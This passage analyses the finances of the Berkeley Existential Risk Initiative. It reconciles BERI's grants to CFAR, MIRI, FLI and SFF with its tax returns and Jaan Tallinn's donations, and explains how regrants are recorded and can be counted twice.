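The 2017 grants come to $470,000 if FLI's $50,000 was a separate grant:

$200,000 + $100,000 + $150,000 + $20,000 = $470,000

That would leave $198,662 of BERI's 2017 expenses for everything else. If FLI received only $100,000, the remainder would be $248,662. Both remainders are plausible, because Open Philanthropy's grant of $403,890 was based on a budget for a year and a half, or about $112,000 for the last five months of 2017, and BERI had other costs from earlier in the year. So BERI could have afforded all the announced grants, but we can't tell from its total expenses which figure for FLI is right.

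BERI awarded CFAR $100,000 in December 2017 but owed only $67,964 in all at the end of that year. If it had recorded the grant in 2017 and paid none of it by then, it would have owed at least $100,000. BERI must therefore have paid some of the grant in December or left it out of its 2017 accounts. The gap in CFAR's 2018 figures is about $200,000 if CFAR received the grant in January and about $300,000 if it received the whole sum in December.

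The announced grants for 2018 total $905,000, about $2.9 million less than BERI's expenses that year. Some of the difference may be grants made after April, when Timelines Wiki's entries end, and some went to BERI's staff, its work with universities and its grants to individuals. The amount that went to other organizations is unknown, but later tax data suggest an upper limit.

Intellispect, a website that compiles charities' tax data, lists 18 grants by BERI from 2018 to 2022, totaling $5,923,837. The grants to CFAR in early 2018, the later grants to MIRI, the money that started SFF and two small grants in 2022 make up about $3.9 million of that. The remaining $2 million or so went to grants that no announcement identifies. Even if BERI made all of those grants in 2018, at least $900,000 of that year's unexplained spending must have gone to something else. This estimate assumes that Intellispect's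 list is complete and includes the roughly $2 million for SFF.

Some of the unidentified money probably went to CFAR. The *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page on Impala, a fundraising data service, lists CFAR's total from BERI as $1.7 million. The three announced grants and a 2022 grant of $70,125 account for $1.07 million of that, so CFAR seems to have received about $600,000 more at other times. This supports the inference that BERI made further grants to CFAR after March 2018, but Impala doesn't give the years, so its total doesn't show how much of the money dates from 2018.

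The largest recipient of BERI's money listed on Impala is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, at $2.5 million. The foundation manages donor-advised funds, and the total may include the money BERI provided to start SFF in 2019. This is a guess based on the size of the sum, since Impala doesn't list a purpose.

### The grants on CFAR's own return

CFAR's 2018 return does not name BERI, but it gives more detail on the house that BERI's $800,000 grant helped to buy. It lists CFAR's property at a cost of $1,734,000, before $28,900 of depreciation. This is close to the $1.75 million estimated from the rise in CFAR's debts, though it could include some of the renovation. BERI's grant was about 46% of the listed cost. The return also lists a building deposit of $55,020 from the previous year, so CFAR had put down some money before BERI awarded the grant in January.

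Receiving the money from BERI instead of an individual donor could also have affected CFAR's status as a public charity. Under the test CFAR used, a charity normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Gifts from one person count toward that third only up to 2% of total support, or about $175,000 for CFAR. The cap doesn't apply to gifts from other publicly supported organizations.

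CFAR reported a public share of 86.87% for 2014–2018. If it treated BERI as publicly supported, all of BERI's $1 million counted toward that share. If the $1 million had instead come directly from one person who gave nothing else, the share would have been about 77%. CFAR would have passed easily either way, so it did not need BERI as an intermediary to pass the public support test.

### The missing $2.6 million of revenue

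BERI's income in 2017 is harder to explain than its spending. The known gifts are the $50,000 in start-up money, including $14,838 through EA Funds, the grant from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's December donation and two other donations of $100,000 each:

$50,000 + $403,890 + $5,000,000 + $200,000 = $5,653,890

$8,278,780 − $5,653,890 = $2,624,890

Further gifts from Tallinn could account for most or all of this. If the $2 million or more that he gave on top of the December donation also came in 2017, at most about $600,000 came from other donors.

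But Tallinn could have given it later. BERI's revenue for 2018 and 2019 was about $2.5 million, enough to include another $2 million from him, and BERI was still making grants with his money then. MIRI credited Tallinn in October 2017, which suggests that he had given or promised BERI something by then, but it could have been far less than $2 million.

Part of the gap could also be money that Tallinn had pledged but not yet paid. If he had firmly committed in 2017 to give money over several years, BERI would have counted most of it as revenue that year under accrual accounting. The December figure of "about $5 million" might then cover only what he had paid.

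BERI's published donor list should make it possible to choose between these explanations. BERI designed the list to show who was behind each gift, even when the legal donor was a company or foundation. The list may name the person who advises a donor-advised fund or controls a private foundation, so a gift Tallinn made through such an entity could appear under his own name. If he agreed to be named for all his gifts, a large sum listed under unnamed donors in 2017 would point away from him.

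A surviving copy of BERI's page has these rules but not the table of donors, so the test has not been done. The page also links to audited financial statements for 2017, which may show how much of BERI's income came from its largest donor. The page has no audited statements for 2018, the year of the $800,000 grant to CFAR, and the 2019 statements were only reviewed, which is less thorough than an audit.

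The most likely explanation is that Tallinn gave or promised BERI more than $5 million in 2017. He is BERI's largest known donor, and BERI was already making grants before his December gift. Open Philanthropy's only documented grant from 2017 is the $403,890 already counted, although the EA Forum's entry on BERI reports that it had given more than $3.3 million by July 2022, which would be enough to cover the gap. No source confirms that the missing money came from Tallinn.

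### How the Donations List Website records a regrant

Vipul Naik created the Donations List Website to track donations that are public or that donors have chosen to share. Rice's *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* explains that each entry lists the donor, recipient, amount, and date, and usually a cause area such as AI safety. Readers can look up donations from one donor, to one organization, or between a particular pair, along with documents that mention both.

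The site is less systematic about the reasons for a donation. Rice listed recording them more systematically as a possible improvement, because donors' reasoning was scattered across blog posts and comments. No purpose is on record for BERI's first grants to MIRI and FLI.

Rice gives BERI as an example of an organization with two pages, one as a donor and one as a recipient. BERI's page would not open, so it is unknown which grants the site lists or which sources it cites for them. Under Rice's description, a grant from BERI to MIRI would belong on BERI's donor page, because BERI owned the money and decided to pay it out. Tallinn's donation to BERI would be a separate entry on BERI's recipient page. The site also has pages for "influencers", people or groups who steer money that others give. Critch could qualify, since he helped make grants with Tallinn's money.

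Matching entries on the Donations List Website would only weakly support BERI's announcements, because the compilers rely on what donors and recipients make public. Rice worked on both the website and the Timelines Wiki page about BERI, so if both have the same figure, it may well come from the same BERI blog post. A tax return is better evidence because an officer of the charity signs it under penalty of perjury.

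Separate entries for each step help people trace money through an intermediary. One commenter on Rice's tutorial had used the site to find out where their own funding originally came from. Rice described looking for indirect funding from Open Philanthropy to MIRI by finding organizations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and had also donated to MIRI. BERI had done both, but Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for BERI's staff and BERI's work with CHAI, so someone using this method could wrongly conclude that Open Philanthropy had paid for BERI's grants to MIRI.

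### Counting the same money twice

If a list includes both steps of a regrant, adding up its entries counts the regranted money twice. Suppose BERI paid CFAR's $800,000 out of Tallinn's $5 million. The list would show $5 million from Tallinn to BERI and $800,000 from BERI to CFAR, for a total of $5.8 million, although Tallinn gave only $5 million.

The error grows when the money passes through another intermediary. BERI granted about $2 million of Tallinn's donations to SFF as starting funds, which SFF then used for grants. Someone who added Tallinn's gift to BERI, BERI's grant to SFF and SFF's grants would count the same money three times, for a total of about $6 million.

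Adding up revenue from tax returns also counts the same money twice, since BERI reports the original gift as revenue and the next charity reports the grant as revenue. The two returns can be for different years. Tallinn's donation is in BERI's revenue for 2017, but the $800,000 is in CFAR's revenue for 2018.

To total what donors gave to the field, it makes sense to count Tallinn's gift to BERI and leave out the grants BERI made from it. A total of what MIRI received should include only the payments to MIRI, as MIRI's list of top contributors does.

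The Donations List Website has a setting that shows only donations by individuals. This would leave out BERI's grants, which would avoid counting the same money twice but would not show where the money went after it reached BERI. The full list would show this, but a reader would have to avoid adding BERI's grants to the donations that funded them.

### The money left in 2022

In its tax return for 2022, as Intellispect reproduces it, BERI reported that it had shut down the Support Fund and given the remaining money from BAXCI, its Bay Area community project, to another organization for a similar program. It also reported that it had finished its last grants to individuals, closed that grants program, and given the leftover money to an organization with a similar program. BERI had planned to hand off its program of grants to organizations in 2019, so the grants program it closed in 2022 was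 probably only the one for individuals.

The return lists just two grants to US organizations in 2022:

- $70,125 to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong.
- $20,996 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that acts as the legal home for other people's projects, for "Survival and Flourishing".

BERI did not say which closed program either grant came from. Lightcone is based in Berkeley and works with the same community that BAXCI was meant for, so the $70,125 was probably BAXCI's remaining money, which would make the $20,996 what was left from the individual grants. Both matches are inferred from the recipients' names and purposes. BERI also gave $298,299 to organizations or individuals abroad that year, and one of the two grants could be part of that sum.

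It is less clear what happened to the Support Fund's money. The fund received property worth $1,532,801 in 2018, but BERI reported no contributions from related organizations in 2022. If the fund had anything left, it either gave the money to BERI before 2022 or sent it elsewhere.
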